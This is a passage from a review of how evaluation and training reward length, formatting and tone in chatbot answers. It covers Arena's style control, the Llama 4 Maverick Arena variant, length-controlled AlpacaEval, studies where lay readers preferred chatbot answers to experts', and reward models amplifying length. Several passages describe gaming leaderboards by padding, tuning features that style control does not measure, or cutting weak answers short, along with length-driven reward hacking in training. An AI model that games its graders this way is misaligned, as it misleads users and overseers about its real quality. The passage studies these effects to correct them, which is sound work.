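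A third study compared different kinds of rater on the same answers. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model say which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and then checked how often raters had chosen that answer. They combined the results in a measure called strength:

strength = (agreement beyond chance) × (share of pairs where the trait differs)

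With chance agreement set at 50%, strength is the share of all pairs in which the vote favored the trait, minus the share in which it went against it. On 10,000 English conversations from Arena, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. Two answers often differ in layout and less often in correctness, and a trait that rarely differs can't reach a high strength even if voters always reward it, so this ranking does not prove that voters care more about layout than truth. A language model also judged which answer was more correct, and it may have missed errors.

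In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo rated the same answers, all three favoured formatting and length. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert ratings, 0.37 in both non-expert samples and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. On average, these preferences were about a seventh weaker among experts than among non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts do.

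### How Arena's style control works

Public rankings built on such votes reflect the voters' taste for layout. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published a correction for this in *Does style matter?* The post opens with users' questions about why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

LMSYS computes the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking with a logistic regression that estimates each model's strength. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost.

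Style control adds four columns to each row, for length in tokens, number of lists, number of headers and number of bold elements. For length, the entry starts from

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then normalises the values so that the effects of the four features are comparable, and runs the regression again:

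probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

This is the formula for cue bias from the first section, with four cues. The gap between the models' strengths, s and t, stands in for the difference in quality, each z is the normalised difference in one feature, and each g is that feature's weight. The new strengths, the style-controlled scores, estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout.

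LMSYS also ran the regression with only some of the features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has a larger effect than lists, headers and bold text combined. If s equals t and the layouts are alike, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. One extra unit each of lists, headers and bold text would together raise the probability of winning an even match from 50% to only about 52%. If a unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, two answers often differ in length by that much. A model whose answers were always one unit longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 Elo points from length alone, more than the 26 points that separated first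 from eighteenth place in August 2026.

The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is included in the regression. Long answers tend to contain lists, so if length is left out, the weight for lists also reflects the effect of length.

The small Markdown weights seem to contradict Movva's result, in which formatted answers won about 60 votes in 100 on Arena even after adjusting for word count. This is probably partly because LMSYS estimates a separate strength score for each model. If good models tend to use more Markdown, those scores include the advantage that Movva's regression attributes to formatting. The two studies also measured length and layout differently, and Movva's excluded maths and coding questions.

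### Which models moved

The next table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Models can share a rank because LMSYS treats scores too close to separate as ties.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
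| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most. On prompts that Arena classifies as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

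LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, presents more recent weights only in charts and describes them as fairly stable over time. The 2024 table appears to be the latest to give exact figures, and it is probably still a fair guide to how much length counts in ordinary chat.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style has different effects when models answer with web search. It set the search leaderboard to show ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, uncorrected for style, by default while it studied the difference.

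### Tone, emojis and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two more style features to the regression, the number of emojis and the tone, because recent models had begun to sound more emotional. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of each model's side of the conversation, from "very negative" to "very positive".

Arena reports that cheerful answers won more often, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants insults. When Arena added the new features to its regression, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

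Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a related but different model named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was competing on Arena, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers." In its statement, Arena objected to the labelling but did not call the tuning itself cheating. It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to update its policies.

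Findeis and colleagues measured the difference by giving the public model the prompts from the released battles and comparing its answers with the Arena version's. The strength was 0.97 for verbosity, which means that the Arena version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It was 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone. The Arena version was also slightly worse at following the format the user had asked for (−0.14). The comparison does not show how many of the model's wins came from these differences in manner.

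Style control reduces the reward for such tuning, but only for the features it includes. Its 2024 version would have corrected for the extra length and bold text but not for the enthusiasm. A developer who knows which features the regression contains can tune for others, such as addressing the user personally, which also differed sharply between the two Maverick versions.

### The same method on other leaderboards

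Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, collects votes in its own chat application by occasionally showing users an answer from a second model beside one from the model they are using. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

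Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Because o3 did not consistently use Markdown, users often saw its answers as plain text. The correction makes sense here, because a developer could fix the formatting without improving the model's answers.

Loading time is harder to correct for fairly. Users preferred answers that took longer to appear, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models take longer because they do think longer. In comparisons between versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, the thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time nevertheless moved Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking from second to seventh. Correcting for a feature that goes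 along with better answers can take away credit that the model earned.

AlpacaEval applies the idea to an automatic judge. The benchmark gives each model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things: which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length. The length term is

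φ × tanh((length of model's answer − length of baseline's answer) / standard deviation of the difference)

where φ is a weight fitted for each model. The tanh function flattens out at large values, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 adds little. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and calculated what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long.

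They then tested the correction by prompting GPT-4 Turbo for answers of different lengths. Its uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction removed most of the gain from padding but not all the loss from brevity, possibly because the concise answers left out useful content.

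The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models, a gain that size could still be chance (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control when Dubois and colleagues made the comparison, so they were matching a ranking by voters who also favoured length. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 favoured length even more than the voters did, but it does not show that the corrected ranking is closer to the models' real quality.

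Dubois and colleagues also saw that a developer could cheat by cutting answers short wherever a model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and raise the model's score to reflect what it might have written. To prevent this, they limited the size of φ so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and second to length.

### When the correction removes merit

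Every style-controlled ranking comes from a regression on existing votes rather than an experiment that varied only style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes its answers longer and also more likely to be correct. When those answers win, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness.

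Suppose that voters give 0.10 of the 0.249 weight to length for its own sake and 0.149 to the better content that comes with it. This split is invented, but the regression would fit the votes equally well with any other. Style control takes about 43 Elo points from a model whose answers are one unit longer than its opponents'. Under this split, 17 of those points are a fair correction and 26 are a penalty for telling users more. If the split were reversed, most of the deduction would be fair.

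The 0.249 estimate for length may not suit the correction LMSYS uses it for. The regression gives each model its own strength, which already accounts for the model's usual length. It therefore has to estimate the effect of length from votes where a model wrote unusually much or unusually little compared with its opponent. LMSYS then uses that estimate to adjust for lasting differences between models. This works if voters treat a model's usual wordiness the same way as its occasional wordiness. But a model may write an unusually long answer because the subject needs more explanation, while another model pads every answer. In that case the correction would be too lenient on the model that always pads, or too harsh on a model that is thorough for good reason.

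In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term for this to the regression. An answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, so this correction can't take away credit for a better answer. Arena also added a term for models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. This correction could take away such credit, since a model that continues smoothly from the text of another of the company's models may be giving the user a better answer.

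A randomised experiment would settle much of this. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run trials of length and Markdown. Zhang's method would suit the Markdown trials. Researchers would remove the formatting from half the answers at random and see how many votes those answers lose.

### Style as something users want

Some preferences for style need no correction. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and bold type helps a reader find an important warning in a page of instructions. LMSYS itself says that style matters to people as well as content. If most visitors like bulleted answers and will keep reading them on similar sites, a ranking that credits bullets accurately reflects which model they will enjoy using.

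The case for separating style from content is strongest when style is easy to change. A user who dislikes long answers can ask for shorter ones, but no instruction gives a model knowledge it lacks. Dubois and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark score should not depend heavily on the prompt, because people generally want to know about the model itself. Where people read an answer also matters. Headings don't help in a telephone assistant, and asterisks make text harder to read on a screen that doesn't display Markdown.

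Users can't tell from a ranking, with or without style control, whether an answer is true. Style control reduces the credit a model gets for a tidy list, but it can't correct for errors that the voters missed.

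## Lay readers who rate the chatbot above the expert

Arena's voters compare one chatbot with another. Other researchers have compared chatbots' answers with those of programmers, doctors and lawyers, and readers have often rated the chatbot at least as highly. Few studies show that the preferred answers were less accurate or that a surface cue made readers prefer them. A study would have to show both to support the claim that people prefer well-written wrong answers to plainly written correct ones.

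*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2023) compared answers to programming questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) compared answers to medical questions, and *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde et al., 2024) compared legal advice. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak et al., 2023) also compared medical answers, but its raters were health professionals. The table covers only ratings by people who did not know who had written each text.

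| | Raters | Who checked accuracy | Chatbot's text compared with the expert's | What raters preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers, mostly students | The researchers | Longer (266 tokens against 214), more formal, more positive | The human answer 65% of the time |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 online participants | Four physicians who knew an AI had written the answers | About as long (40 to 44 words against 47), easier to understand | Accurate AI answers over doctors'; inaccurate ones about level with doctors' |
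| Schneiders and colleagues | 50 and 78 UK residents | Nobody | Shorter (124 words against 170), more complex | The chatbot's advice, by 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 9 |
| Ayers and colleagues | Health professionals | Nobody, as a separate question | Four times as long (211 words against 52), warmer | The chatbot's reply 79% of the time |

### Wrong answers to programming questions

Programmers answer one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow. Kabir and colleagues put 517 of these questions to the free version of ChatGPT and checked its replies sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of the replies, using a strict standard under which one misused term made an answer count as incorrect.

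Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones, shown in the same format. The questions came from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The programmers could run the code and search the web, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or about two minutes per answer.

The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. As a group, they still favoured the more accurate human answers, preferring them in 65% of comparisons and rating them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.21 for the chatbot's.

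When the programmers did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT had got five of the eight questions (63%) wrong, so someone who chose its answers for their style, regardless of correctness, would have picked wrong ones about that often. The programmers made only about 20 such choices, so the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. Those who chose ChatGPT's answers apparently hadn't noticed whether they were right, but nothing suggests that the errors appealed to them. If the accepted human answers were correct, the programmers preferred a wrong answer to a right one in about 27% of comparisons. None of the other three studies shows this as clearly.

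In interviews, seven of the twelve participants attributed their mistakes to explanations that had seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Kabir and colleagues blame ChatGPT's polite language, textbook style and comprehensiveness. Their analysis of 2,000 other pairs of answers is consistent with this. ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher on a measure of confident, influential wording, and 85% of them had a positive tone, compared with 73% of the human answers. ChatGPT also warned less often about side effects.

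This is still weak evidence about style, because the researchers did not vary it and people can be wrong about what swayed them. Of the six programmers who gave language style as a reason for their choices, two preferred the casual style of the human answers. The programmers also recognised ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, even though its source was hidden, so any distrust of AI may have reduced its votes.

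### Medical answers that physicians doubted

Shekar and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate AI answers directly. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. The journal *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Nobody wrote the low-accuracy answers to be wrong. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers by their verdicts, with

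score = 3 for each "yes" + 2 for each "maybe" + 1 for each "no"

Answers that scored 10 or more out of 12 counted as highly accurate, and the other 44% counted as low in accuracy. The low group contained doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones, because an answer that one physician called accurate and three called possibly accurate scored 9.

Each participant read ten question-and-answer pairs, drawn from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. Participants rated each answer separately rather than choosing between two answers to the same question.

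| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Readers trusted accurate AI answers significantly more than doctors' answers. They also trusted inaccurate AI answers slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance, so the result does not show that people prefer inaccurate AI advice to a doctor's. Readers could hardly tell when an AI's advice was doubtful. In this sample, 44% of the AI answers were in the low-accuracy group, as were about 42% of the AI answers that readers called valid.

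The doctors' answers were also a less reliable standard than they seem. Six other physicians judged GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know the source, rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Some answers may have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew an AI had written them.

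Length can't explain the ratings, because the word counts did not differ significantly. Shekar and colleagues also found no significant difference in sentiment or in a standard readability score, and concluded that language had not affected the comparison. But the readability score depends on the length of words and sentences and doesn't register typing errors. One doctor's advice on taping fingers contained "iif", "gt", "circulaiton" and an unclosed bracket. Readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand whether or not they were accurate. Fluency could therefore have made the AI seem more trustworthy, although clear explanations also help patients.

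The stated source also affected readers' trust. In a further experiment with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues randomly attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The label "Doctor" made people trust accurate AI answers more but had no significant effect on their trust in inaccurate ones.

### Legal advice that nobody checked

Schneiders and colleagues asked UK residents to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property problems. Three specialist lawyers wrote one answer to each of 18 problems, and GPT-4o wrote another. Each participant saw nine problems with a lawyer's answer and nine with GPT-4o's.

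In the first experiment, the 50 people who did not know the source rated the chatbot's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. If the differences between each person's two averages follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second rated the chatbot higher. Another 50 people saw each answer labeled with its source, and their averages were 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could be due to chance.

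Nobody assessed the accuracy of either set of answers, so these results don't show that readers preferred worse advice. Schneiders and colleagues considered accuracy irrelevant to their question, which was how readers react. Some of the answers did conflict. One person asked about a metal fence that the council had rejected. ChatGPT advised going along with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or colour only in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a reader who trusted ChatGPT might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

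Readers preferred ChatGPT's legal advice although it was shorter than the lawyers', so judging quality by length would have favoured the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. ChatGPT's advice scored 72 and the lawyers' 57 on Lix, a readability measure on which higher scores mean harder text. This doesn't fit well with Shekar's study, in which people found the AI's answers easier to understand, although readers in the legal study did not rate how easy the texts felt to read.

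Another proposed explanation is that chatbots often sound surer than they should, whereas lawyers tend to give both sides of an argument and warn against firm conclusions, partly because clients can sue them. The confidence heuristic would then favour the chatbot. The published examples are less clear-cut, since ChatGPT also told people to gather evidence or consult a solicitor. Nobody has tested these explanations by rewriting the same legal advice in a simpler or firmer style.

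### Doctors' replies a quarter as long

Ayers and colleagues used licensed health professionals as raters, who should be much harder to mislead about medicine than lay readers. They took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers, and had ChatGPT answer them in December 2022. For each question, three of the professionals compared the two replies without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good in quality, against 22.1% of the doctors', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6%.

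The raters' training makes it unlikely that the chatbot's advice was often dangerous, but doesn't show that the advice was more accurate. Ayers and colleagues averaged the raters' opinions because they had no independent standard of the right answer, and they asked about "the quality of information provided" without separating correctness from completeness. The five raters also co-wrote the paper, though blinding should limit the effect of any hopes they had for the result.

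By the first section's formula, a 78.6% preference for the chatbot means that d + w × c, its advantage in quality plus the cue bias, is about 1.30. That total fits equally well whether the chatbot's advice was much better (d = 1.3) and raters had no cue bias, or the advice was slightly worse (d = −0.2) and length and warmth together added 1.5.

Length alone could plausibly account for much of it. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a correct answer scored 0.70 lower on this scale with crowdworkers when it was half as long. Going from 52 words to 211 doubles the length about twice, so at the same rate the longer reply would gain 1.40 and get about 80% of the votes. This comparison is rough because the 0.70 comes from different raters and doesn't reflect length alone.

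Arena's style control couldn't separate the two explanations here, because the replies differed too consistently in length. Three-quarters of the doctors' replies had 62 words or fewer, and three-quarters of the chatbot's had 168 or more. Ayers and colleagues also analysed the longest quarter of the doctors' replies separately, but that quarter starts at 62 words, far short of a typical chatbot reply.

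The chatbot's replies were also warmer. One person had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor who replied listed warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list after two paragraphs about concussion, and added advice to rest. The raters scored the doctor's information slightly higher, 4.67 out of 5 against 4.33, but the chatbot's empathy much higher, 4.67 against 2.33. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, so in this case something other than the rated quality of the information decided their preference.

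Preferring the chatbot's replies may have been reasonable, because a frightened patient can benefit from kindness as well as accuracy. The comparison is also weak evidence of how doctors write to their own patients, since these doctors were volunteers answering strangers on the internet.

### What later comparisons add about length and warmth

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot higher for quality, empathy and trust. The researchers coded the replies and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help and a clearer structure, and seemed less hurried, but also had more biomedical information. This rules out a purely stylistic explanation but doesn't show how much style mattered. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that the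 researchers had attributed to a physician.

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96 for satisfaction, while clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and scored 3.05. Longer replies from clinicians earned higher satisfaction, but the length of the AI's replies made no reliable difference. Readers may prefer longer replies only up to a point, which the AI's replies had already reached. But clinicians' longer replies may also have scored higher because they told the patient more useful things.

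In some tasks, warmth is part of what the reader needs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (2024), 188 people, most of them health workers, compared ChatGPT's replies to complaints with those of a hospital's patient relations staff. Between 87% and 97% preferred ChatGPT's, depending on the complaint. ChatGPT's replies averaged 238 words, while the staff's averaged 76. A person who complains about rude treatment wants an apology and an explanation, so that preference should not all be treated as bias.

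Raters don't always prefer longer replies. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advice on medicines, although their median reply was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. But the evaluators recognised the chatbot's text in 209 of 210 cases, so the comparison was not effectively blind. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (2024), raters read answers in Chinese to questions from autistic people. They preferred the physicians' answers 47% of the time, ChatGPT's 35% and those of the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot 18%.

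Patients' ratings also depend on the kind of question. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (2025) had a panel of patients rate replies to messages about cancer. When a message asked for general education, they rated the chatbot about as complete and trustworthy as the physicians. When it involved a medical decision, they rated 45% of the physicians' replies mostly or fully complete, but only 15% of the chatbot's. Patients evidently judge what a chatbot tells them as well as its manner, though they can notice an incomplete answer more easily than a false one.

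Researchers can remove the difference in length by telling the chatbot how much to write. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) told ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. Their survey measured whether people could tell the two apart and how far they trusted chatbots, but not which replies they preferred. Using the same instruction in a study like that of Ayers and colleagues would show how much of the chatbot's lead remains at equal length.

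### When the chatbot may also be right

The studies of programming and medical answers from 2022 and 2023 used models that made many errors. With newer models, a reader who prefers the chatbot may be choosing the more accurate source.

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit on ten criteria. More than 90% of ratings were favourable on nine criteria for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on seven for GPT-5. For replies by people whom Reddit tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavourable on nine criteria. GPT-5 did less well on empathy, references and recognising uncertainty, so the assessors were not giving polished answers top marks on everything.

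Clinicians also rated a chatbot above other clinicians in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026). Three clinicians scored answers about glucose monitoring without knowing the source, and gave the chatbot's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for those of other clinicians. The chatbot looked up relevant documents before answering, which should reduce errors. Neither result proves that the chatbot was more accurate, because the halo effect may have raised its scores, but expert raters are better placed than the public to notice bad advice.

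Chatbots don't always outscore experts, even in 2026. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in intensive care. They gave high empathy scores to about 43% of the physicians' texts and 42% of the AI's, a difference well within chance. The estimate for AI drafts that physicians had revised was 85%.

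If the chatbot is more accurate, d is positive, and surface cues push votes in the same direction as quality. Its lead over the expert then doesn't show that readers are mistaken, though the lead may still be larger than the quality justifies. Cue bias is also harder to detect from such a comparison, because a reader who checks every claim and one who responds only to tone will usually choose the same answer, differing only when the chatbot is wrong.

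In Shekar's data, readers called 95% of accurate AI answers and 87% of inaccurate ones valid. As a rough illustration, suppose they judged a newer model equally well, and only 5% of its answers were inaccurate. About 4.6% of the answers they approved would then be inaccurate, compared with 5% if they had approved everything. About 88% of the answers they rejected would be accurate. Newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot than GPT-3's, in which case readers would do even worse.

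## How a small human preference for length grows in reward models

A reward model can favour long answers much more strongly than the raters whose choices it learned from. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this growth in three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT, from an OpenAI project, holds about 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, labelled by human raters. Stack holds 100,000 pairs from technical question sites, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs from conversations, with no human judgments. A language model wrote both answers in each pair under different instructions, such as an added request to be unhelpful, and the instructions determined which answer counted as better.

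### Length in the labels and in the scores

A rule that always picks the longer answer matches 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels, where guessing would match 50%. WebGPT's human raters therefore had the weakest tendency towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Findeis and colleagues, in which a language model told to prefer longer answers matched about 57% of the human votes in Arena and 58% of the human choices in PRISM.

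Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score sets of eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. To compare that with the 55.7%, suppose that scores and lengths follow bell curves. If their correlation is r, the longer of two answers then gets the higher score with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.72, that is about 76%. The table gives the corresponding estimates for the other datasets and the reward models' accuracy, meaning how often they agreed with labels they had not seen in training.

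| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Instructions to a model |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer answer scores higher (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

The comparison is rough because the eight answers came from one model and the labelled pairs did not. But the gap is widest on WebGPT, where the labels depended least on length. The WebGPT reward model was also only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

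### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Rewards rose too. To find out how much of the rise came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. They call the result the *non-length reward gain*:

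non-length reward gain = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (average reward after − average reward before)

The non-length gain would be zero if training only moved answers from short bins to long ones, however much the overall reward rose. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 and the non-length gain was 0.02, so length accounted for about 98% of the improvement. The non-length gain was 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack. The model's answers on Stack had little room to grow because they were close to the length limit from the start.

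One weakness of the WebGPT figure is that few answers after training were as short as the original ones, so few bins contained enough of both for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept answers to about 120 tokens. Length still accounted for most of the improvement, with a non-length gain of 0.03 out of 0.20 overall (15%).

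In a further test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, the length formula gives a 156-token answer a score of 1 and a 78-token answer a score of 0.5, regardless of content. Language models acting as judges then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula won 56% of comparisons, and the one trained with the learned reward model won 58%. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

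The judges did not simply vote for longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetition and padding, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the reward models had learned little beyond length than that the judges favored padding.

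All these results come from one small model, whose answers were judged by OpenAI models prompted to imitate human raters. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour length themselves. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from larger models. It compares the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers grew by 39% to 45% at all three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also won more often against reference answers of similar length, so in this case longer answers were only part of the improvement.

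### Why the preference grows

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in how a reward model learns. Over several passes through the training data, they recorded how much higher it scored the preferred answer in each pair than the rejected one. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, meaning the model barely favoured either answer. It made confident predictions for only a small share of the pairs, and most of these favoured the longer answer, both when the raters agreed and when they didn't.

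Reward models probably amplify the preference for length because length is easy to detect and works the same way for every prompt, while the other reasons for a choice vary. A rater may reject one answer for a wrong date and another for a condescending tone, and a small reward model may fail to detect either.

Reinforcement learning then strengthens the preference further, and it would do so even if the reward model copied the raters perfectly. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the result if training runs to its optimum. For a choice between a long and a short answer, it comes to

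new odds of a long answer = old odds × e^(g / λ)

where g is the difference in reward. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time and the reward model reproduces this exactly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, g is then about 0.23. Suppose also that the starting model writes long and short answers equally often. With λ at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues normally used, the odds become about 300 to 1. With λ at 0.12, their stronger penalty, they are still about 7 to 1.

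Raters in the example choose the shorter answer 44 times in 100, yet a model that maximises the reward almost never writes it. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and real answers come in more than two lengths, but the example shows why the language model's behaviour can be much more lopsided than the votes.

### Raters, synthetic labels and learning

Raters' preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because longer answers often contain more. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer while changing nothing else, then shorten the result under the same restriction, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three paid raters compared the two versions and explained their choices. Excluding ties and three-way splits left 89 usable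 pairs.

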